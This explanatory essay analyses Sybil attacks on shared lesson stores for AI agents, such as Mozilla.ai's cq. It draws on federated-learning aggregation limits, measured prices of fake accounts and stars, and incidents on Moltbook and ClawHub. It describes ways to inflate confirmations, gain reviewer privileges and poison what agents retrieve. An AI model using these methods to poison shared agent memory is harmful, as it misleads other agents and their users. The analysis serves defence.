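# Sybil contributors in pooled agent lesson stores: what should count as one voice?

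## What is a pooled agent lesson store, and where does it count contributors?

A pooled lesson store is a shared collection of short pieces of advice that many AI agents write, confirm and read. An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before they release it, so an agent that spends an hour getting past a fault today won't remember it when the same fault appears tomorrow. With a store outside the model, one agent can write down what it found, and other agents can search the store before they begin similar work.

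There is some evidence that a lesson store helps agents. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested a store called Spark on simulated customer requests at a bank. Agents that could write and read lessons, and that received only a verdict of right or wrong after each task, succeeded 1.6 times as often as agents working from the bank's policy documents alone. When the agents also received the correct solution after a failure, the figure rose to 2.6 times. Each of two models also did better with a store that the other had built than with no store.

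A lesson from a single session may be wrong because the agent misread an error or the fault lasted only ten minutes. Designers of shared stores therefore give a lesson more weight as more contributors report that it worked for them. This is sensible as long as the reports come from different sources, and it requires someone to decide what counts as a contributor.

A *lesson* is advice drawn from an agent's experience, such as a warning about how an interface behaves. A *confirmation* is a contributor's recorded statement that a lesson is right or worked for that contributor. *Promotion* happens when a lesson gains enough support for the store to offer it to others as trusted. Some stores require a fixed number of confirmations for promotion, called a *quorum*.

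Among contributors, an *agent instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own session and task. A *user account* is a registered identity that one or more instances act under, and an *organization* is the company or other body that deploys the agents and is responsible for them. One developer may open twenty instances under one account in an afternoon, and a large company may hold thousands of accounts. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) groups agent memory in a similar way, with each agent's private memory nested within its organization's memory, which is nested within a wider community's. Agents share a trusted domain within an organization but not across the community, so a count of confirmations matters more at the community level.

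A *Sybil* is one of several seemingly separate identities that one party controls. In a Sybil attack, that party uses its identities to produce by itself the agreement that a store was supposed to gather from many parties.

### One lesson's path through cq

The most fully documented design for a public store of this kind is cq, from Mozilla.ai. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), an exploratory draft dated March 2026, describes the design and likens it to Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, with agents as both writers and readers. cq calls its lessons "knowledge units" and their promotion "graduation".

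Web services answer each request with a numeric code, such as 200 for success or 429 for too many requests. In Wilson's running example, the payment company Stripe answers an over-limit request with 200 and puts the error in the body of the reply. A program that checks only the code will treat the refused request as completed. The lesson is to check the body for an error whatever the code.

Suppose an agent runs into this while writing payment software and calls an operation named `propose`, which submits a lesson in three parts: what happened, why it matters and what to do. In Wilson's design, the lesson goes first into a local store, a small database on the developer's own machine. In the current software, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *CLI*, a proposed lesson goes straight to a shared server if the user has connected the program to one.

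The shared server holds the organization's store. A new lesson waits in a queue until a human reviewer approves or rejects it, and searches return only approved lessons. Once the Stripe lesson is approved, a colleague's agent that is about to write payment code can find it with `query`. Mozilla.ai's first announcement, *cq* (2026), states the intention that "Knowledge earns trust through use, not authority." The agent can therefore call `confirm` if the advice proves correct, or `flag` if it is wrong, out of date or a duplicate.

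The last stage is the public commons, which is open to agents everywhere. A lesson that looks useful beyond one organization becomes a candidate, and an agent removes the organization's details. Human reviewers then check the lesson for quality, safety, vendor neutrality and general use. The organization keeps its own copy whatever the reviewers decide. People who work outside any organization can nominate lessons directly from their local store. These lessons get a lighter check first, then the same final review.

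By the end of this path, the Stripe lesson in Wilson's example has confirmations from 847 agents in 312 organizations and a confidence score of 0.94. These figures are illustrative. The example dates the first sighting to January 2025, before Mozilla.ai began building cq in March 2026.

### Where the design counts contributors, and what a false one gains

**Submissions.** Wilson would flag any entity that contributes a disproportionate volume in one subject area. An attacker with ten accounts can stay under the threshold by putting a tenth of the volume through each. The draft also suggests making it hard to introduce a new claim and easy to confirm an existing one. That would discourage a flood of junk, but it would also make it easier for a Sybil attacker to confirm a claim from many accounts. Wilson's concern here is that if contributors had to stake money on their lessons, a rich company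 could absorb the penalties and push advice such as "Always use our API". The draft therefore ranks stakes below human review and independent confirmation by peers, which makes it more important that the peers really are independent. A later section covers what an additional identity costs.

**Confirmations and flags.** Here the rules are exact, and they are already in the software. Mozilla.ai's reference page *Schema* gives every new lesson a confidence of 0.5. Each confirmation adds 0.1, each flag subtracts 0.15, and the score cannot leave the range from 0 to 1:

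confidence = 0.5 + 0.1 × (confirmations received) − 0.15 × (flags received), for as long as the total stays between 0 and 1.

Five confirmations thus take a new lesson to the maximum, and four flags take it to zero. (The 0.94 in Wilson's example could not arise this way, since every reachable score is a multiple of 0.05. It presupposes some finer rule.)

The confidence score affects what agents see. An independent review of the code, also titled *cq*, found that the local search ranks each lesson by its relevance multiplied by its confidence, and a query returns five results by default. For example, two new lessons on Stripe's status codes might be equally relevant, but one true and the other false. If nobody answers them, five confirmations of the false lesson double its ranking score, and four flags against the true one reduce its score to zero.

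The published format does not specify whether an attacker needs nine identities to make nine statements. A confirmation request contains only the lesson's identifier, and the lesson's record keeps a running total without listing who confirmed it. A server could still refuse repeats, because each confirmation arrives with an access key that the server issued to an account. But someone who later reads the record cannot tell whether nine accounts confirmed the lesson or one account was counted nine times.

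Wilson's draft adds a rule that a lesson's confidence begins to fall after 90 days without a new confirmation. This protects well against advice that has gone stale through neglect, but it does little to stop a contributor from keeping a stale lesson alive by confirming it every quarter with a few extra identities.

In the draft, an agent's reputation rises when it shares a lesson and three other agents independently confirm that the lesson solved their problem. A ring of Sybils could build reputation by confirming one another's harmless and correct lessons for a while. It is unclear what they would gain, because the documentation page *Architecture* states that every lesson receives the same review regardless of the contributor's history, so a better reputation would not help a false lesson pass.

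However, it could make its holder a reviewer. Wilson proposes graduated privileges to cope with millions of submissions. Newcomers may propose lessons but not review them, experienced contributors review promotions into an organization's store, and the most trusted review promotions into the public commons. The draft's contributor agreement forbids self-review, but a person could still approve their own lesson under a second name, and a reputation system that mistakes Sybils for peers would give that name the reputation it needs to review. The draft would withdraw privileges from reviewers whose approvals later attract many flags, but this helps only after the damage is done, and only if honest agents notice it.

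cq sets no fixed quorum for promoting a lesson. A lesson becomes a candidate based on how often it is confirmed and whether it appears to apply generally, and a human then decides whether to promote it. False confirmations can therefore get a lesson in front of the reviewer with an impressive record, but they can't promote it on their own. This human review is a safeguard, and probably the best one in the design.

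Wilson acknowledges that reviewers judge whether a lesson looks correct, general and safe, and that none of them can reproduce the conditions in which the agent observed it. A reviewer who reads that Stripe reports refused requests as successes has to judge the claim by how plausible it sounds and how many confirmations it has. The less the reviewer can test, the more the count is likely to influence the decision. Mozilla.ai also acknowledges, in *First Line of Defense for cq*, that people approve lessons with a quick look and a click and tend to trust automated output over their own judgment. That post concerns developers who might let a password or an internal address slip into a lesson, but the same habit would make it easier for a false lesson to pass.

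Reviewers may also merge several nominations into one broader lesson. Wilson imagines three companies each reporting duplicate messages from a payment provider, and a reviewer combining their reports into a general rule. Software would group similar nominations and draft the rule for approval. If one party had submitted all three nominations, the merged lesson would record three independent sources when there was only one.

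### What is running now

Much of this is still a plan. Wilson's draft lists four milestones: a local store, a store shared within one organization, a public commons that agents can only read, and a public commons that agents can also write to, with identity checks, reputation scores and human review. As of late November 2026, cq had reached the third. Local stores work, and any team can run its own shared server with a review queue. Mozilla.ai opened a hosted service in spring 2026. *cq exchange* describes how a user signs in with a GitHub or Google account, creates access keys for any number of agents, and receives a private space plus read access to the commons. Mozilla.ai fills that commons itself, and its documentation page *Introduction* still lists community nominations and shared spaces for organizations on the roadmap.

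The defences are less advanced than those in the diagrams. The independent code review *cq*, which covers one version from spring 2026 or earlier, found that the review queue, access keys and confidence arithmetic worked. It found no identity system or automatic safety filter in the code that handles proposals and searches. The current record format also has no field for a contributor's reputation or for the number of organizations behind a lesson.

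Outsiders cannot yet add lessons to cq's public commons, no matter how many identities they have. The present risk is in shared team servers, where an administrator usually knows who holds the accounts. The rule for counting contributors to the writable commons is still open, so this is a good time to ask what it should be.

Other stores also weigh contributors, some with less human review. Spark, which Tablan and colleagues first described in 2025, offers agents four operations: search, add a lesson, extend a lesson, and report whether a lesson helped. Spark uses the reports to estimate trust, and ranks search results by trust and relevance. When a new contribution restates a known lesson, Spark adds it to the existing one as supporting evidence. An attacker could therefore try to strengthen a lesson by resubmitting it in other words, without using the reporting operation. Filters automatically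 reject malicious and low-value contributions, and no human took part in curation in the set-up that Tablan and colleagues tested. Their experiment does not show how well Spark resists such an attack, because all the contributors were the researchers' own agents and nearly every verdict came from a deterministic check against the known right answer.

The software company SAP runs a store for some of its internal teams. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the store had processed 900 contributions by 22 July 2026, and that 417 of them produced no stored lesson. Developers checked a sample of the 417 and found that almost all repeated something already in the store. Colleagues who use the same tools ordinarily repeat each other this much, even without an attacker. SAP's store also gives its lessons a trust score, which the team is still working on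 calibrating. Context Hub, a library of programming documentation for coding agents, is loosely related. In *Let’s Help Agents Share Their Work*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes early work on collecting agents' feedback there, for humans to use when they update the documents.

### How many voices?

All of these designs have the same problem. Suppose one person at one company runs a thousand agent instances under ten user accounts, and every instance confirms the Stripe lesson. A store would record a thousand voices if it counted instances, ten if it counted accounts, and one if it counted organizations. Under cq's current scoring, one confirmation would leave a new lesson at 0.6, while ten would take it past the point where more confirmations matter.

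This matters even if the person is honest. The company might route all its traffic through a faulty gateway that turns every 429 into a 200, so that all thousand instances truthfully report the same thing and are wrong about Stripe. Or the instances may have worked on different projects over several months, which would make their agreement worth much more than one report. Or the person might sell a rival payment service and have told the instances what to confirm. The total doesn't show which of these happened, whether it is a thousand, ten or one.

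## Why do majority rules and robust aggregation need a limit on bad participants?

Researchers in federated learning faced a closely related problem years before anyone built a store for agents' lessons. In federated learning, many clients train one model together while each keeps its own data. The clients may be phones that learn to predict the next word on a keyboard, or hospitals that learn to predict which patients are likely to die. In each round, a central server sends the current model to the clients, and each client trains it a little further on its own data. The client then returns an *update*, a list of numbers giving its proposed change to each of the model's parameters. The server combines the updates and adjusts the model.

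The server has no access to the data behind an update, so it cannot verify the update and can only compare it with others. A lesson store similarly relies on agreement between contributors, because nobody can repeat what each agent saw. Robust aggregation combines many contributions so that a limited share of bad ones cannot decide the result. The limit is needed because each method below loses its guarantee once bad clients exceed a certain share.

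### How a server can combine updates

The usual method is a plain average, and it has no tolerance at all. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single bad client who knows the other updates can make any average, weighted or not, come out as it likes. Suppose 100 honest clients each propose to raise a parameter by 1, and an attacker wants the result to be 50. The attacker sends 4,950, and the average of the 101 values is 50. ("Byzantine" is computer scientists' term for a participant that may do anything, including lie and collude.)

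Bad values can do harm without being extreme. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a model to recognize handwritten digits on 40 machines, two of which learned from false labels, with 0 swapped for 9, 1 for 8 and so on. Under plain averaging, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8%.

Yin and colleagues studied two replacements for the average. The *coordinate-wise median* takes each parameter separately, sorts the proposed values and keeps the middle one. It brought accuracy back to 87.2%. If fewer than half the clients are bad, the median always lies within the range of the honest values, however extreme the bad ones are, because there are too few bad values to push every honest value to one side of the middle.

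The *trimmed mean* also handles each parameter separately. The server chooses a share β below one half, discards that share of the values from each end, and averages the rest. This gave 86.9% in the same test. β must be at least as large as the share of bad clients, since all the bad values might lie at the same end. Any remaining bad value then lies between honest values. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires the server to choose β in advance, and so to have some idea of how many bad clients to expect.

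*Krum*, by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. With *n* clients, of which at most *f* are bad, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest total. It ignores more distant updates because two colluding clients can defeat a rule that picks the update closest to all the others. One sends an update so remote that it moves the centre of the whole group away from the honest clients, and the other sends an update at the new centre, which the rule then selects.

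Krum requires *n* to be greater than 2*f* + 2. At most *f* of an update's *n* − *f* − 2 neighbours can be bad, so at least *n* − 2*f* − 2 are honest, and the condition guarantees at least one. Krum may still select a bad update, but only if it lies about as close to its honest neighbours as the honest updates lie to one another.

### A worked example with 100 honest clients

Suppose that 100 honest clients take part and that an attacker adds bad ones.

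| Rule | Condition | Bad clients tolerated | Registrations that break the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No bad clients | 0 | 1 |
| Mean trimmed by 20% at each end | Bad share at most 20% | 25 | 26 |
| Krum | Total greater than twice the bad clients plus 2 | 97 | 98 |
| Median | Bad share below one half | 99 | 100 |

With 100 honest clients and 25 bad ones, the total is 125, and the trimmed mean discards 25 values at each end, which is just enough. With 97 bad clients, the total is 197, and Krum requires more than 196. With 99 bad clients, the median is the 100th of 199 values, which is still honest even if every bad value is higher than every honest one.

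An attacker who can register new clients can reach all of these limits without compromising an honest one. If the population were fixed at 100 clients, the attacker would have to corrupt 50 of them to defeat the median. Registering new clients instead takes 100 of them, but the attacker doesn't have to break into anything.

In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) ran a smaller experiment of this kind. They divided the records of 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which together trained a model to predict deaths. Either 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils joined after ten rounds. The researchers scored the model on how well it ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

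With five Sybils sending the same random update, a third of all participants, plain averaging scored 0.568 and the median 0.892. With ten Sybils, the median scored 0.500, and both Krum and the trimmed mean did worse than chance. When the Sybils instead trained on real patient records with the outcomes reversed, five of them had little effect on the median, the trimmed mean or Krum, which all scored about 0.88. Ten of them lowered the scores to between 0.11 and 0.19, which means the model had learned to rank the patients backwards.

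An attack could fail even when Sybils made up half of the participants. When ten Sybils each added a large amount of separate random noise, Krum still scored 0.897 because the noisy updates were too far apart to count as neighbours. The attacker also has to coordinate the Sybils to suit the aggregation rule.

An aggregation rule that looks only at the updates can't be relied on once half or more of the clients are dishonest. Suppose 100 clients send one update and 100 others send its opposite. If the honest and dishonest groups changed places, the server would receive the same 200 updates, so any rule that gives the right answer in one case gives the wrong answer in the other. The server needs outside knowledge to tell the two cases apart. Tertulino and colleagues mention one method, FLTrust, in which the server scores each update against its own small clean dataset and can survive a malicious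 majority. The equivalent for a lesson store would be to reproduce the lesson in a test environment. An operator that can do that hardly needs to count how many contributors support the lesson, but Wilson's draft for cq assumes that reviewers usually can't reproduce lessons.

### Staying under the limit is not enough

The guarantees end at the limits in the table, but they become weak well before that. Krum's proof requires the correct update to be larger than the typical scatter among honest updates by a certain factor. The formula from Blanchard and colleagues gives a factor of about 21 when ten bad clients join 100 honest ones, and about 1,370 when 97 do. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a slightly altered Krum tolerates any number of bad clients below one half, which would raise the limit here from 97 to 99. But its error bound grows similarly, by a factor of 90 between 10 bad clients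 and 99.

The median has a similar weakness. Its theorem holds only if the share of bad clients plus two statistical error terms stays below one half. One of these terms grows with the number of parameters, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a model with thousands of parameters and only 199 clients.

*Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a small example of how the median can fail. Three honest clients propose −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for a parameter, which average 0.1. Two bad clients propose −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, which is an honest value, as the theory predicts, but it moves the parameter in the opposite direction from the honest average. The more the honest clients disagree, the further a bad minority can shift the median.

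### Why can't the server simply tell the clients apart?

If the limits depend on who registers, the natural remedy is to check that each new client is a separate party. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which gave the attack its name, argues that a large system cannot do this reliably for strangers without a trusted authority.

His model makes the defenders' job fairly easy. Every message arrives within a known time, nobody can jam the network, and cryptography works. Participants know one another only through messages, with no physical connection to identify them. Some follow the rules, while others may do anything their computing resources allow. An identity is anything that persists from one message to the next, such as a fingerprint of a cryptographic key, and anyone can generate as many as they like. If defenders cannot establish that identities are separate under these conditions,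 they cannot do so under harder ones.

Without an authority, a participant can test newcomers itself. According to Douceur, two identities can only prove that they belong to different parties by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one party needs for one. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ten times that participant's computing power can pass as ten participants. The tests must also all happen at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and claim any number of identities.

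Alternatively, a participant can accept a newcomer if enough of the identities it has already accepted vouch for that newcomer. If five are enough, an attacker who gets five identities accepted can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Even an attacker with no more computing power than the weakest honest participant can get multiple identities accepted if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 100 honest participants, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of five, so twenty identities each get the five endorsements they need.

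Three conditions would prevent a bad party from presenting many identities. All participants would need nearly identical resources, everyone would have to test all identities simultaneously, and each identity would need more others to vouch for it than there are bad participants in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system. He also calculated that if a system tolerates a share φ of bad identities, and each bad party can present *g* identities, the system tolerates only a share of about φ/*g* bad parties. For example, a rule that withstands 10% bad identities withstands about 1% bad parties if each has ten identities.

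Most real systems do have an authority of some sort, as Douceur acknowledges. Several systems of the time identified computers by their internet addresses, and so relied, perhaps without their designers noticing, on the organization that allocates addresses. He warned that a change made for unrelated reasons, such as a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, could remove these systems' protection. The hosted version of cq similarly relies on GitHub and Google, because users sign in through them. Those companies set their registration rules for their own purposes, which are unlikely to include protecting lesson stores.

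Later researchers did not find an easy solution. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers on the problem, and about half either recommended certification by an authority or described the attack without offering a solution.

### How many bad clients do real systems face?

The limits would matter less if attackers never came near them. Experts have disagreed about whether attackers do, partly because they have imagined different attackers.

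Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that research on attacks had become unrealistic. Published attacks assumed control of up to 25% of clients, and published defences allowed for up to 50%. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 per device, buying that many would cost over $6 billion. The attacker could instead rent or build a network of hijacked phones, but would have to evade security software and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. People with those skills and that much access could make more money from bank fraud.

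Based on surveys and discussions among experts, Shejwalkar and colleagues considered 0.01% of clients a practical upper limit for attackers who take over devices and write their updates directly, and 0.1% for those who can only tamper with training data. At these shares, even plain averaging still worked reasonably well. On a standard set of photographs, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% under the direct attack and to 85.1% under the data attack. On handwritten characters, the direct attack reduced accuracy more, from 83.4% to 73.4%. With robust rules, even 1% bad clients reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings.

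The paper also assumes that deployed systems are already protected against Sybil attacks. It adds that if an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, the provider should fix its account checks before deploying federated learning. This is good advice, but the low shares therefore describe systems in which someone has already solved the Sybil problem.

*MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) replies directly to this argument. It agrees that taking over real phones is expensive, but proposes an attack that doesn't require them. An attacker can use free emulator software to run many imitation phones on one computer and register each as a client. These fake clients have no real data, only the model that the server sends them. The attacker picks a useless model, for instance one with random parameters, and in every round each fake client sends a greatly magnified update pointing from the current model toward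 the useless one.

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients. With plain averaging, ten fake clients were enough to make the model no better than random guessing. With a trimmed mean, 100 fakes lowered accuracy on a dataset of shopping records by 32%, and 250 lowered it by 49%. They reported fakes as a fraction of genuine clients, so their "10%" and "25%" are 9% and 20% of all clients.

Both of these shares are within the trimmed mean's limit. Cao and Gong even gave the server the exact number of fakes, so that it could cut the right number of values from each end. The cut probably removed the fakes' enormous values. But if these all lie at one end, the cut at the other end removes only honest values, and the average of the rest shifts toward the fakes' end. Cao and Gong suggest that such attacks work best when they push in a consistent direction from round to round, so that their effects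 do not cancel out.

However, these were simulations, and nothing in them checked whether a client was a real phone. Android had a service for detecting tampered devices, which Shejwalkar and colleagues count among an attacker's obstacles. Cao and Gong show what fake clients can do once admitted, but do not measure how many a commercial service would admit. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places the two kinds of attacker on a single spectrum of cost and impact, with the fake client at the end that requires the least knowledge and ability.

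### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still usually assumes an honest majority. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), for example, ran its experiments with 20 clients and allowed at most eight bad ones, because nine would have violated Krum's condition. Operators of open systems can't choose the number of attackers to suit the defence. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) tested its defence with 40% bad clients but considered such a share unlikely in a real system, arguing that an attacker could hardly control so many participants.

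Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, mostly agree with Shejwalkar and colleagues, although they allow for more bad clients, between 1% and 10%. They stress that a server usually picks a random subset of clients for each round. If it picks 10 out of 100, by their calculation an attacker must control about 71 of the 100 to be 99% certain of having at least four bad clients in a round. In their tests, several attacks that had looked strong under generous assumptions became unreliable under realistic ones, although some still worked well on images and text.

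The case for low shares of bad participants rests on devices being hard to break into. Random selection does not protect against an attacker who can register freely, because the clients are selected from whoever has registered. Such an attacker would need 245 registrations to make up 71% of a system with 100 honest clients. Opening that many accounts would be easy if nobody checks them, though hijacking that many phones would be hard.

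The same paper lists the defences that 14 federated learning platforms offer, and only three platforms include a robust rule such as Krum. This could mean that operators see little danger, or that they rely on controlling who joins. Either way, most of these systems do not use robust aggregation for protection.

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) notes that an attacker may only need to register several fake clients that send nearly identical updates, and that some systems respond by limiting how many new clients can join in each round. *XFED* (2026) agrees that emulators make fake clients cheap to multiply, but notes that they are less useful where the system verifies its clients.

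The hospital experiment gives the clearest evidence on verification. Tertulino and colleagues added a gate that accepted updates only from hospitals with a credential from a trusted issuer, such as a licensing board. The gate rejected every Sybil, and the model performed as if there had been no attack even when Sybils made up 60% of those trying to take part. But it could not stop a licensed hospital from cheating. When the two largest hospitals reversed their own outcomes, the average score with the gate and plain averaging was 0.411. With the gate and the median together it was 0.893, because two bad hospitals out of ten are a minority. The gate kept the number of bad participants under the limit, and the median did its work below it. (The researchers also tested FoolsGold, a defence based on similarity between updates, which a later section discusses.)

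My reading would be wrong if taken as a verdict on phones, where device checks may well keep fakes rare.

A public lesson store is closer to the case Cao and Gong describe, because an agent is software and has no phone to inspect.

### The limit applies to each lesson separately

A vote on a lesson is a simple case of the median. If a confirmation counts as 1 and an objection as 0, the median is 1 exactly when confirmations are in the majority. The limit of one half therefore applies to votes too, but to a much smaller group of participants.

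In federated learning, each update covers the whole model, so an attacker with 5% of the clients has about 5% of the say on every parameter. Contributors to a lesson store respond only to lessons that they have used. Suppose that four honest agents have tried some obscure interface and object to a false lesson about it. Five false confirmations outvote them, and it makes no difference if the store has a million other honest contributors who have never heard of the interface. (cq's scoring gives an objection one and a half times the weight of a confirmation, so there the attacker would need six confirmations to cancel four flags, provided the score does not reach its floor or ceiling along the way.)

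The attacker can also reuse the same identities across lessons. In a store with 1,000 honest contributors and 2,000 lessons, where each honest contributor responds to ten lessons, the average lesson has five honest responses. Six Sybils are only 0.6% of all contributors, but each can respond to all 2,000 lessons, which gives them a majority on the average one. An operator who looked only at the share of bad accounts in the whole store would think it very safe.

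Random selection weakens attackers in federated learning, but it is hard to use in a lesson store. A store could ask randomly chosen contributors to judge a lesson, but most of them would know nothing about the interface it covers. So the store has to let contributors choose where to respond, which lets an attacker concentrate on the lessons with the fewest honest responses.

Honest mistakes reduce the margin further. Suppose that nine honest agents respond to a false lesson, and three of them confirm it because they misread an error. An attacker can then win the vote, seven to six, by adding four false confirmations. As in the example from *Fall of Empires*, disagreement among honest participants helps the attacker.

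An attacker needs more Sybils to win a majority as more honest agents object, but a fixed quorum that counts only confirmations takes the same number however many object. If 400 honest agents object to a lesson, the attacker needs 401 false confirmations to win a majority but only five to meet a quorum of five. If two honest agents object, three false confirmations win the majority, while the quorum still takes five. A quorum therefore protects better on topics where few honest agents object, and a majority protects better where many do.

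A store could require both, so that a lesson needs five confirmations and more confirmations than objections. This solves the problem on busy topics, but it can shut out true lessons on quiet ones. If only four honest agents use an interface, their confirmations alone can never bring a true lesson about it to five.

To choose a quorum, the operator needs to know the attacker's *identity budget*, the number of identities the attacker can ever control in the system. With a budget of 20, a quorum of 21 ensures that at least one confirmation is honest, and a quorum of 41 ensures that most of them are. But many useful lessons will never get 41 honest confirmations. And if the attacker can always register one more account, the budget has no limit and no quorum is large enough.

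## How cheap is one more contributor?

An operator can roughly estimate how many identities an attacker can afford by dividing the attacker's budget by the price of one identity. Researchers have recently measured some of these prices, mostly on social networks and software registries, and found a range from a fraction of a cent to about five dollars.

### Agent instances are almost free

Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote, opened in late January 2026. The security company Wiz describes in *Hacking Moltbook* how the site had left its database open to anyone. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, and it had no way to check whether an agent was an AI or a person with a script.

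This ratio is a poor guide to what a typical owner did. Gal Nagli of Wiz told the Associated Press that he had directed his own agent to register a million users (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). If the 1.5 million included all of these, the rest average about 29 per owner. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, collected 30 days of public activity and grouped agents by the X account that had claimed them. The account of Moltbook's founder, who created many agents for maintenance and testing, had claimed 2,328, and the next largest had claimed four. But their data cover only 11,874 agents, so they could have missed large groups that never posted.

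Nagli said he could register a million agents in minutes, according to *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, the computing cost per agent would be close to nothing.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 of 1.5 million registered agents, or 12%, had posted or commented. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched 27,270 agents for signs of shared control, such as identical posts or numbered names, and found at least one sign in 13.7% of them. Some of the signs are weak, since an agent may reply to its own post even if its controller runs no other agents. But 136 differently named agents posted the same instruction for creating a crypto token 2,411 times.

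An attacker who only wants volume doesn't need many identities. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) attributes 32.4% of 405,707 comments to four accounts, and infers from their precise timing that one person ran all four. Extra identities become useful when a system counts each one only once, however much it posts.

### ClawHub's counter did not require identities

ClawHub is a public registry of "skills", packages of instructions that give the OpenClaw agent new abilities. Its search ranks skills partly by download count. The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill* quotes a security researcher, O'Reilly, who was able to raise one skill's count to over 4,000 because ClawHub did not check for repeated downloads by the same person.

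Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a larger test in March 2026. The security company's researchers published a skill that reported each user's name and network domain back to them, and used a bug in ClawHub to request more than 20,000 false downloads. The skill rose to first place in its category. Over the next six days, other people's agents ran it about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities. When the researchers asked their own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendars, it picked the same one because of its high score. ClawHub fixed the bug within a day of their report.

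These were not Sybil attacks, because nobody needed a second identity. Even ClawHub's normal procedure ignored repeat downloads only within the same hour, so one user could be counted 24 times a day. A high price per identity protects a lesson store only if the store also ties each confirmation to an identity and refuses repeats. The result also suggests that a false count can quickly lead to real use, although a download is a weaker endorsement than a confirmation.

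### A phone check usually costs cents

Many platforms send a code to a new user's phone, and sellers openly offer to pass this check for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of daily prices from some of the largest sellers. The underlying paper, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The index records the asking price of one verification, which is not quite the price of an account that works and lasts.

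In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. Prices also varied by platform, with global averages of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. A store that accepts phone numbers from any country gets little benefit from Japan's rules, since an attacker can buy in the cheapest country.

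The researchers also tested the market by trying to verify American Facebook accounts. About 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another. If the buyer pays for failed attempts, each successful verification costs between 1.1 and 4.8 times the listed price.

The Cambridge announcement gives no price for GitHub or Google accounts, which cq's hosted service relies on, or for accounts that need only an email address. Email-only accounts probably cost less than accounts with a phone check, but that is a guess.

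### Attackers can also buy the endorsements

An attacker can pay someone who already has accounts instead of acquiring their own. GitHub users can give a software project a star to show approval or to bookmark it, and other developers consider the number of stars when choosing software. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists sellers who charged between $0.10 and $2 per star in July 2024. The smallest order listed was 20 stars at $0.12 each, so $2.40 would buy more than enough endorsements for a quorum of five.

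Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single project and did almost nothing else. They also looked for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred at least ten of the same projects, with at least 25 of the group starring each project within 30 days. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. After they removed projects that had probably received fake stars without seeking them, 18,617 projects remained, with 3.81 million of the stars from about 301,000 accounts. That is about 13 stars per account, so sellers were reusing accounts.

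These are suspicions, but two checks support them. The method found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the suspected projects and 57% of the suspected accounts had disappeared from GitHub, compared with about 5% of projects and 4% of accounts in random samples.

Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of all stars in a month. But in July 2024, one in six projects that received at least 50 stars that month had a fake-star campaign.

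Buyers benefited modestly. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more genuine stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of genuine stars, and the effect turned negative after two months. Only 78 of the projects reached GitHub's trending list. He and colleagues suggest that people may look at other signs of quality before giving a star. An agent that takes the highest-ranked lesson without checking anything else would be easier to fool.

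### What does an age rule cost?

A store can refuse confirmations from new accounts. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) mention a possible minimum account age on ClawHub in *Skills That Don't Exist*, a study of how often agents recommend nonexistent skills. They say an attacker would need little privilege to publish a malicious skill under one of the invented names because "ClawHub accepts week-old accounts". They give no source for this remark and did not test it, and it is unclear whether ClawHub rejects younger accounts.

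A seven-day minimum account age, if there is one, delays an attacker but adds almost no cost. The wait is the same for any number of accounts, so an attacker who opens 41 on Monday can use them all the following Monday. An attacker who plans ahead can keep a stock of old accounts and not wait at all. The rule does help against an attacker who reacts to a new lesson on the same day, and it gives the operator a week to notice a burst of registrations. Limiting each party to one new account a day would be much stronger, because 41 accounts would take 41 days to open, but the operator would have to know which accounts belonged to the same party.

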